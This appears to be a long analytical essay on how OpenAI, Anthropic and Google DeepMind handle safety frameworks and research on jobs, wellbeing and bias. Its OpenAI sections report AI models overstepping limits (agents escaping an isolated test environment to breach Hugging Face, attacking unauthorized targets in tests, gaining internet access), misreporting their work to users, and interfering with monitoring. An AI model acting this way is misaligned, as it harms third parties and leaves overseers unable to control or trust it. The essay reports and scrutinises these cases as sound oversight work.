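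Removing persuasion from the tracked risks was a bigger change. In 2023 OpenAI tracked the risk that a model could manipulate people, and defined the Critical level as a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (a public guide to how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

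Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to AI persuasion but said this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He is right that OpenAI is responsible too, because a government can teach people to recognise propaganda but only OpenAI can delay one of its own models. OpenAI still studies persuasion, but a bad result no longer triggers a rule in the framework. The Model Spec is also a weaker protection than it may sound, because OpenAI rewrote it in October 2026 and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

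In 2025, OpenAI also added a clause that allows it to lower its requirements in a risk category if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions are fairly strict, and outsiders should know from the announcement if OpenAI uses the clause. But the clause still lets the least careful company affect OpenAI's standards. Anthropic cited the same competitive pressure when it dropped its pledge to pause.

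In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November.

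### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

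Because the tests could not settle the question, OpenAI assumed the more dangerous answer, and the framework's High level required safeguards. OpenAI monitored use automatically and reserved advanced abilities for trusted users. It also offered $10 million in credits to people who wanted to use its models for cyberdefence. The framework says that OpenAI should contribute to better defensive tools at this level, so this was a duty to people outside the company, and the dollar figure makes it easier to check.

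Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework. OpenAI had also promised safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI may also have violated SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

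Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the rule, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". According to OpenAI, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

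In the safeguards column for the High cyber level, the 2025 text requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the next column, which describes the risk. The Midas Project's reading of the rule is therefore the plainer one, though OpenAI's account of its purpose is plausible. But the rule is about large-scale use inside OpenAI, so the allegation may depend more on how widely OpenAI's staff used the model than on its sale to customers.

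OpenAI's interpretation would be easier to accept if the company had published it earlier, but it explained the rule in the document that accompanied the first model the rule might have restricted. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over a cyberattack in July, and the title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

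### Astra reaches the Critical level

The July attack began when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

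Critics told Fortune (2026) that these models seemed to have already reached the Critical level. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI planned to have Critical safeguards before going further. His question was relevant because the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. It is less clear whether the models met the definition of Critical. They acted without human guidance, but a single break-in does not show that a model can defeat many well-defended systems, and people could disagree about whether the attack was new enough to count.

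OpenAI has never designated those models as Critical. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the first model to receive that rating was Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, so the public learned of it unusually quickly.

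OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Constantin reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needed.

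The framework also depends on the staff who do the testing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained. Outsiders could check this more easily if OpenAI published how many people work on these tests and who leads them.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). After further tests, it had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI published the system card and began releasing Astra, first to a limited group of organisations.

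Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on the public version might mistake legitimate work for misuse and could slow or stop a long task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might have to review the action that triggered the safeguard, but a task running through the API would stop. The warning is useful to customers because it describes what could go wrong and where.

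Because of the Critical threshold, OpenAI slowed some of its training and withheld abilities it could have sold. But it had not filled the gap in the 2025 framework, and it seems to have released Astra before finishing the rewrite it had expected to publish first.

*Path to Astra* addresses the requirement to have safeguards, but it lists protections for a model that is nearly ready for sale rather than a standard that OpenAI set in advance. Without such a standard, outsiders can judge whether the protections sound sensible, but not whether Astra passed.

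### Limits on what OpenAI could monitor

One of those protections is monitoring the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another program can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that intends to cheat but doesn't write it down.

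The Astra system card has about 28 pages on how well such monitoring works. OpenAI tested it under ordinary conditions and when the model had a reason to avoid detection, and the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation. According to the Associated Press's account of California's lawsuit, OpenAI later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI had also reported in October that agents used inside the company could interfere with its monitoring.

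This limitation makes others harder to assess. OpenAI had warned that finding no failures in its tests did not show that Astra was reliable. Finding none is even weaker evidence if the people and programs monitoring a model see less of what it is doing. The limitation also affects the release decision, because monitoring is one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on to make a Critical model safe enough to sell.

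The evidence on whether Astra respected its instructions was mixed. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI emphasised in its documents that Astra obeyed more safety restrictions overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in simulated tests by the AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version attacked targets it had no permission to touch in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

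The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so the public version may behave differently. Both results can be true, because a model's average compliance across many restrictions can improve even if the model becomes more likely to commit a particular serious violation.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from it. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

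The date training restarted is not entirely clear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed it, which is an odd description if the whole pause ended in early October. Perhaps some training restarted after 11 days and some later. Either way, the pause followed an incident, not a test result that put a model over a threshold.

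OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At the end of September, news broke that it had cancelled the launch because the model did not meet its safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*; Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

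Origo reports that in testing, GPT-6.1 Astra tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely than its predecessor to mislead people about what it had or had not done. Part of the problem came from OpenAI's effort to improve the model by making it work more independently and keep going when it met obstacles, which could include missing permissions.

OpenAI made this decision mainly because of the limits it had acknowledged in the model. It did not say that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed a new capability threshold, and the earlier Astra was already at the highest cyber level when it went on sale. The framework has no threshold for honesty. It lists deception under "Undermining Safeguards", a research category for dangers that OpenAI tracks less closely, and requires only that the safeguards can withstand it. Developers usually mention such behaviour as a caveat in a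 system card and release the model anyway.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since an agent that misreports its work is of little use to a business. But it had a commercial reason to release the model too, so I still consider this the clearest case of a limitation changing what OpenAI did.

OpenAI's explanation did not include a score that the model had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model met the same standard or OpenAI had changed it. OpenAI shelved one version, but Origo notes that the company may train the underlying model further and use it for later releases.

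### What has happened since

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation became public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI treats cyber ability as Critical and AI self-improvement as High, and admits that some results got worse. The framework does not forbid a release with worse results if OpenAI considers the remaining risk low enough. For the High level of self-improvement, the only requirement in its table of safeguards is stronger security.

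In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for it.

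By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a new process and requiring a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. But it said its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework, "may" review these decisions. The 2025 framework requires the group to assess a dangerous model's safeguards before release.

OpenAI has signed agreements with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will conduct two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI linked these agreements to the September White House accord, in which it promised independent assessment.

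The agreements became public in the same week as California's lawsuit. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That may be true, but it is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled the public. No court has yet tested the allegations.

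On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common rules.

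The proposal is sensible because it would turn one of Astra's main limitations into a condition for further development, whereas OpenAI can currently admit the limitation without changing its plans. But OpenAI left developers to agree on the level of monitoring and the size of the permitted advance, so the proposal does not yet commit it to stopping at any particular point.

### Effects on society

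OpenAI applies its strictest rules to tracked categories of danger, but its criteria for those categories exclude most of the social effects it has promised to study. A tracked danger must cause severe harm that is immediate or has no feasible remedy. Job losses could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which the framework would count as severe, but they would probably happen gradually and governments could do something about them. Bias in hiring would fail the same test.

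OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would continue to study how its models persuade people, how they affect users' emotional well-being and whether its products are biased. It gave no date for new results and named no finding that would delay a release. The first nine sections of the Astra card have headings on health, mental health and users under 18, but none on employment, bias or energy use.

The effect of these models on employment is an obvious subject to study. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "a new standard for professional work", and Bloomberg mentions building financial models among the tasks GPT-6.2 Astra is meant to do. If banks hired fewer junior analysts because the model did such tasks well, that would not cross any threshold in OpenAI's framework.

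## Company research on work, wellbeing and society

Economists at Anthropic and OpenAI might be the first to notice if AI led banks to hire fewer junior analysts, because they can study what customers ask the models to do and outside economists mostly can't. Both companies have ongoing research programmes on work, and OpenAI has also studied whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier. Google DeepMind's best-known social research is more theoretical. Some of this research has changed products, but none of the three companies appears to have delayed a release because of what it learned about jobs or wellbeing.

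### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic's societal impacts team started with one researcher, Deep Ganguli. By December 2025 it had nine people in a company of more than 2,000, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025). The team built Clio, a program that uses Claude to sort conversations into topics, so that staff can see patterns of use without reading individual chats. Clio is the basis of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work.

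Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*, described the method behind the first edition:

1. They took a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, dating from December 2024 and January 2025. They left out business customers.
2. Claude matched each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It started with broad groups of tasks and worked down to a single one.
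3. To protect privacy, the researchers ignored any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts.
4. Claude also classified how each person had worked with it. Handing over a whole task counted as automation, as did pasting error messages back until the code ran. Revising a draft together, learning about a subject or asking Claude to check finished work counted as augmentation.

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. People used Claude to some extent for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for three-quarters or more of the tasks in only 4%. Augmentation made up 57% of use and automation 43%.

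The figure of 36% is less impressive than it sounds, because a task counted as one that people do with AI once 15 conversations in a million matched it, and those people may not have worked in the occupation. Handa and colleagues noted that someone who asks how to make a basic omelette isn't necessarily a chef. They also found that people used Claude for at least 10% of the tasks in about 57% of occupations, and called this lower than the 80% of workers forecast in *GPTs are GPTs*. But a share of occupations isn't directly comparable with a share of workers, so the gap doesn't mean much.

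The split between automation and augmentation has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic can't see whether Claude's users heavily rewrite an answer after copying it out of the chat or send it to a client unread. Handa and colleagues acknowledged this. Anthropic publishes the aggregated data, so outsiders can recalculate the percentages, but they can't read the conversations to check whether Claude categorized them correctly.

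### Later editions of the Index

The results had not changed dramatically by January 2026. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that the ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations and that augmentation still made up just over half of use.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and began to record what each conversation produced. The most common products were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). It also compared ordinary chats with Claude Code, its tool for programming and other long tasks. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session took a single instruction. Roughly two-thirds of the difference between the two in how much people delegated came from handling the same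 tasks differently. A count based only on chats would therefore have missed much of the automation.

Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their Claude usage. One in ten thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as the reason. Respondents worried more about younger staff, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job. People who handed the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects.

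That last result is good news for a company that sells automation, but Anthropic interpreted it cautiously. It said that enthusiasts might simply delegate more, and that people can lose skills while reporting that they are learning. The sample is a more serious problem. Women made up 12% of it, and about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey also left out people who don't use Claude, who may include translators whose former clients now use it.

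In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) promised more detailed information from the Index "at a higher cadence", and monthly signals from the survey. The June report was much more detailed, but it is doubtful that Anthropic kept its promise of a higher cadence. In mid-November, its public dashboard for the Index still gave 26 June as the date of its last update. Anthropic may have been collecting data every hour, but the data can give the public early warning only if it is published.

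### Scenarios, an institute and a fund

Anthropic did publish a different kind of economic research in September, a model of the American economy in 2030. The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks that AI may leave alone, assist with or automate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026) gives the main results, in which "cognitive" workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs:

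| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 4.5% among cognitive workers |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 11.9% overall, 17.9% among cognitive workers |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and other workers' wages 33.6% higher. Anthropic also surveyed nearly 11,000 American adults and converted their expectations into the model's terms. The median answer was close to the substantial scenario.

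Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a scenario in which products like its own push unemployment above the 2008 crisis peak. However, NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) noted that the researchers did not predict which outcome was more likely. The extreme case also advertises how powerful the technology might become. The results follow from assumptions about how capable AI will be and how fast firms will adopt it, so they are not evidence of what Claude has done to anyone's job. But they are easier to examine than the Index, because Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* links to a technical report and lets visitors enter their own assumptions.

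This work came from the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic formed in 2026 by combining the societal impacts team, its economists and the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it. In its May agenda, Anthropic wrote that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". It said the Index had led it to share data it would otherwise have kept, and that analysis of cyber threats had affected how it released technology, through Project Glasswing. Only the second example involves a release, and it concerns hacking, a danger the company already had strong reason to consider.

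One question on the Institute's agenda is whether AI companies and governments could together control how fast AI spreads through particular sectors, much as a central bank adjusts interest rates. If they could, Anthropic might respond to a finding that AI was destroying junior legal jobs by slowing its sales to law firms. Anthropic hasn't said what result would make it act.

Anthropic has been far more definite about money. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, commits $200 million to outside research on how society could prepare for AI's economic effects. Possible projects include retraining schemes, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and guaranteed employment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and the fund won't directly pay for anything below $1 million, because Anthropic found it hard to manage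 many small grants. Grants of this size suit large field experiments, but the minimum rules out a small team that wants a modest sum to study one occupation. The projects will also mostly test remedies, and a trial of wage insurance can show whether the insurance helps people without showing how many of them lost work because of Claude.

### What people do with ChatGPT

OpenAI said in 2023 that it was investing in ways to monitor GPT-4's effects on workers. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and moved the team's economic researchers under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI.

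*How People Use ChatGPT*, their biggest study, appeared in September 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations from consumer accounts, without anyone on the team reading them. By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent some 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year. Practical advice, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and computer programming about 4%.

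OpenAI's numbers are a useful check on Anthropic's. Programming dominates the early Economic Index because programmers like Claude, so neither company's data describes AI use in general. OpenAI also left out business accounts, the ones employers would be most likely to use to replace staff. OpenAI has not released the messages, so outsiders have to trust its classifiers, as they do Anthropic's.

Later that month OpenAI released a test called GDPval, which is easier to check. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied real pieces of work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and other professionals compared a model's version with a human's without knowing which was which. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public, so other researchers can run them. It published the first results even though a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, did best. Graders judged that model's work as good as the human's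 or better in just under half the comparisons. But GDPval measures how well models do tasks that somebody has already specified, so, like *GPTs are GPTs*, it can't show whether anybody lost a job.

### A trial on loneliness

In the usage study, about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, or around 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already studied how such conversations might affect people, in a randomised trial published in March 2025.

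For the trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. Each group had one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever the user liked). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

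The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence compared with open-ended ones. Across all nine groups, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

The trial can't show that ChatGPT makes people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, but people decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. An experiment that paid half the participants to stay off ChatGPT for a month would give better evidence.

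OpenAI changed ChatGPT after the trial. In August 2025 it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests, and it reported results the next month with GPT-5.1. This is more than OpenAI has done with any of its research on jobs. It is unclear how much of this came from the trial, because in the same months OpenAI had withdrawn an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, and the parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued the company. OpenAI has not published what reliance score would stop it from releasing a model.

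### Google DeepMind and the ethics of assistants

Google promised research on societal risks in the 2023 White House pledges, in the same loose terms as the other companies that signed. Google DeepMind's largest work of this kind is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a paper of more than 200 pages by Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues about programs that plan and act on a person's behalf. Many of them worked at Google, and others came from universities.

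Google DeepMind's paper *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that an assistant must balance the interests of its user, its developer and society, and that it is misaligned if it favours one of them too much at the others' expense. An assistant that keeps a lonely user talking because this is good for business would favour the developer. One that books every restaurant table in town in case its user wants to go out would favour the user over other people. This is a clearer account of what could go wrong than anything in OpenAI's trial. But the paper is mostly philosophy, with no dataset for outsiders to check and no measurement of how often Google's assistant does either of these things.

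Google DeepMind has used some of its social research in its release rules. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, and said the new threshold built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google does not appear to have held back a model under the new threshold. The threshold covers only manipulation that could cause severe harm on a large scale, so it would not apply to an assistant that wastes a user's time.

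### Who decides what gets published

Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (December 2025) cites four anonymous sources who claimed that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two of its economic researchers. One of these researchers, Tom Cunningham, co-wrote the ChatGPT usage study and left in the month it came out. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays Wired's report, he wrote in his farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

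OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Particle News reports that after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems.

The claim rests on anonymous accounts of conversations that outsiders can't check, and no suppressed paper seems to have become public. But Cunningham is a named researcher with little to gain from the complaint, and OpenAI's reply doesn't answer it, because a team can grow and publish twice as much as before while still withholding its worst findings. Kwon's memo has a similar problem, because people need to know about job losses whether or not OpenAI has a remedy to propose.

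The economists report to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose department also argues the company's case to governments. This puts their work under an executive with an obvious interest in what it says about the company, though it doesn't prove that anyone censored them. Miles Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness team, had earlier said he was leaving partly because he wanted "more freedom to publish" (*Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*).

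Anthropic's researchers need the company's approval too. Ganguli told Field that he had never felt unsupported by Anthropic's leaders in four years, though the company's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit. The team's published work is better evidence. Its researchers used Clio to check Anthropic's safety monitoring and reported that the company's filters had missed a network of bots using Claude to write spam. Anthropic then improved its detection of coordinated misuse. This is the clearest case at any of the three companies of an unflattering finding that led to a fix. However, the fix did little harm to Anthropic's business, since few customers would object to better spam detection. A finding that Claude had put thousands of clerks out of work would be a harder test of Anthropic's support for the team, but the researchers told Field that they can't observe what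 happens after a conversation ends.

Both companies could easily remove much of the doubt by announcing each study when it begins, along with its question and method. Outsiders could then see which studies were never published. Medical researchers already register clinical trials for this reason.

### Twenty per cent of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort over four years. The promise concerned technical safety rather than social effects such as changes in wages, but it had a named team and stated resources, which almost all research commitments on jobs or bias lack.

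OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later, after both of its leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though its use never came close to 20%. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker report that put the team's share of computing power at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

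The promise was loose enough that OpenAI could have given the team a tiny share of its chips and claimed to be on schedule. One of the sources, quoted by Quartz, said OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The base was also fixed at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team should have had 20 units a year on the first reading and 5 on the second. If OpenAI's total supply had tripled by the following year, those 5 units would have been $5/300$, or about 1.7% of it, which falls inside the range that the New Yorker reported.

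OpenAI defended itself differently in a 2024 letter to American senators, saying it had committed the 20% of computing power to safety work across the whole company over several years, and never to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, and most readers took the 20% to be for that team. To check whether OpenAI kept the commitment as it describes it, outsiders would need to know what it counts as safety work and how much computing power that work received. It doesn't appear to have published either.

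Even so, the number was useful, because reporters knew exactly what to ask the team's former members, and the members could answer. OpenAI's promise to study DALL·E's effects on "certain work processes and professions" did not commit any specific resources. Nobody could have written a comparable story about it, because there was no commitment of resources to check.

Anthropic's $200 million is a better commitment than OpenAI's 20%, because a sum in dollars doesn't shrink as the company grows. But the research agenda sets no deadline for spending it, so if three-quarters of the money were unspent in 2030, Anthropic could say it was waiting for good proposals.

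## What studies of many developers show

The cases so far mostly concern OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are richer and more closely watched than nearly all other AI developers. Several groups of researchers have scored many developers at once, and their results can show whether these three are typical. Google and OpenAI have published more than most developers about the social effects that the largest study covers, and Anthropic has published about as much as the average company.

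### A scale from silence to a repeatable test

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined the documents that more than 50 developers issued with 186 models between 2018 and September 2025. They also collected 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes;
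- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- unequal performance between groups;
- energy use and emissions;
- privacy;
- financial cost;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

They scored each subject from 0 to 3. Suppose the developer of Tern, the invented translation program, is writing about bias:

| Score | What the release document contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about bias |
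| 1 | "Our model can exhibit bias" |
| 2 | "Our model scores 82% on a test of gender bias", with no account of how the developer ran the test |
| 3 | The same score, with the test sentences, the method of counting answers and the limits of the result |

The developer would still earn the 3 if Tern had scored 12% or the test were bad. Reuel and colleagues measured whether developers reported something and in how much detail, and left the quality of the tests to future work. They were more lenient about energy and financial cost, giving a developer 1 point just for naming its chips or the amount of computation, because an outsider could use that to estimate the rest.

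Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. For a sample of 390 items, two volunteers scored each item independently, though not always the same two. The pairs agreed exactly on 85% of the items and to within one point on 96%. The scale therefore seems clear enough for different people to use consistently.

### Developers against outsiders

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Developers do report less, but these two numbers exaggerate the difference. Reuel and colleagues scored every release document on all seven subjects, with a zero for each one it left out, but scored an outside study only on the subjects it covered. A release document with an exemplary test for bias and nothing else would average $3/7$, or about 0.43, while an outside study with the same test would get 3.

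The published tables allow a rough correction. About two-thirds of the scores for release documents were zeros, and the rest averaged about 1.7, still well below 2.64. So when a developer did mention a subject at release, it typically gave something between a vague admission and a bare test result. Outsiders had another advantage because, apart from leaderboards, Reuel and colleagues mainly counted peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers rarely accept a paper that doesn't explain its method.

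The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In this table, an outside study that tested ten models counts as ten evaluations:

| Subject | Release documents that mentioned it | Evaluations by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Energy and emissions | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
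| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

Outsiders can study some of these topics even if the developer reports nothing about them. Anyone with access to a chatbot can check whether it produces slurs, and half of the outside evaluations covered sensitive content. But nobody outside the company knows what it paid the people who labelled its data, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of that subject. Outsiders can estimate energy use only if the developer discloses a few facts about its hardware.

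### The fall in reporting on energy and bias

Developers used to report more. These are the average scores for release documents in selected quarters:

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Energy and emissions | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
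| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The first row has only four models, so some of the decline could come from a change in who was releasing models. But Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same company and found the same trend. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined too. OpenAI's reporting on its image generators fits the trend, with a detailed test of bias in March 2025 and none in the two cards from 2026.

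Reporting partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter the study covers. Scores rose for bias, sensitive content and privacy, but reporting on energy fell again and nobody reported on data workers. The scores for that quarter cover 11 models, so a few thorough system cards could account for most of the recovery.

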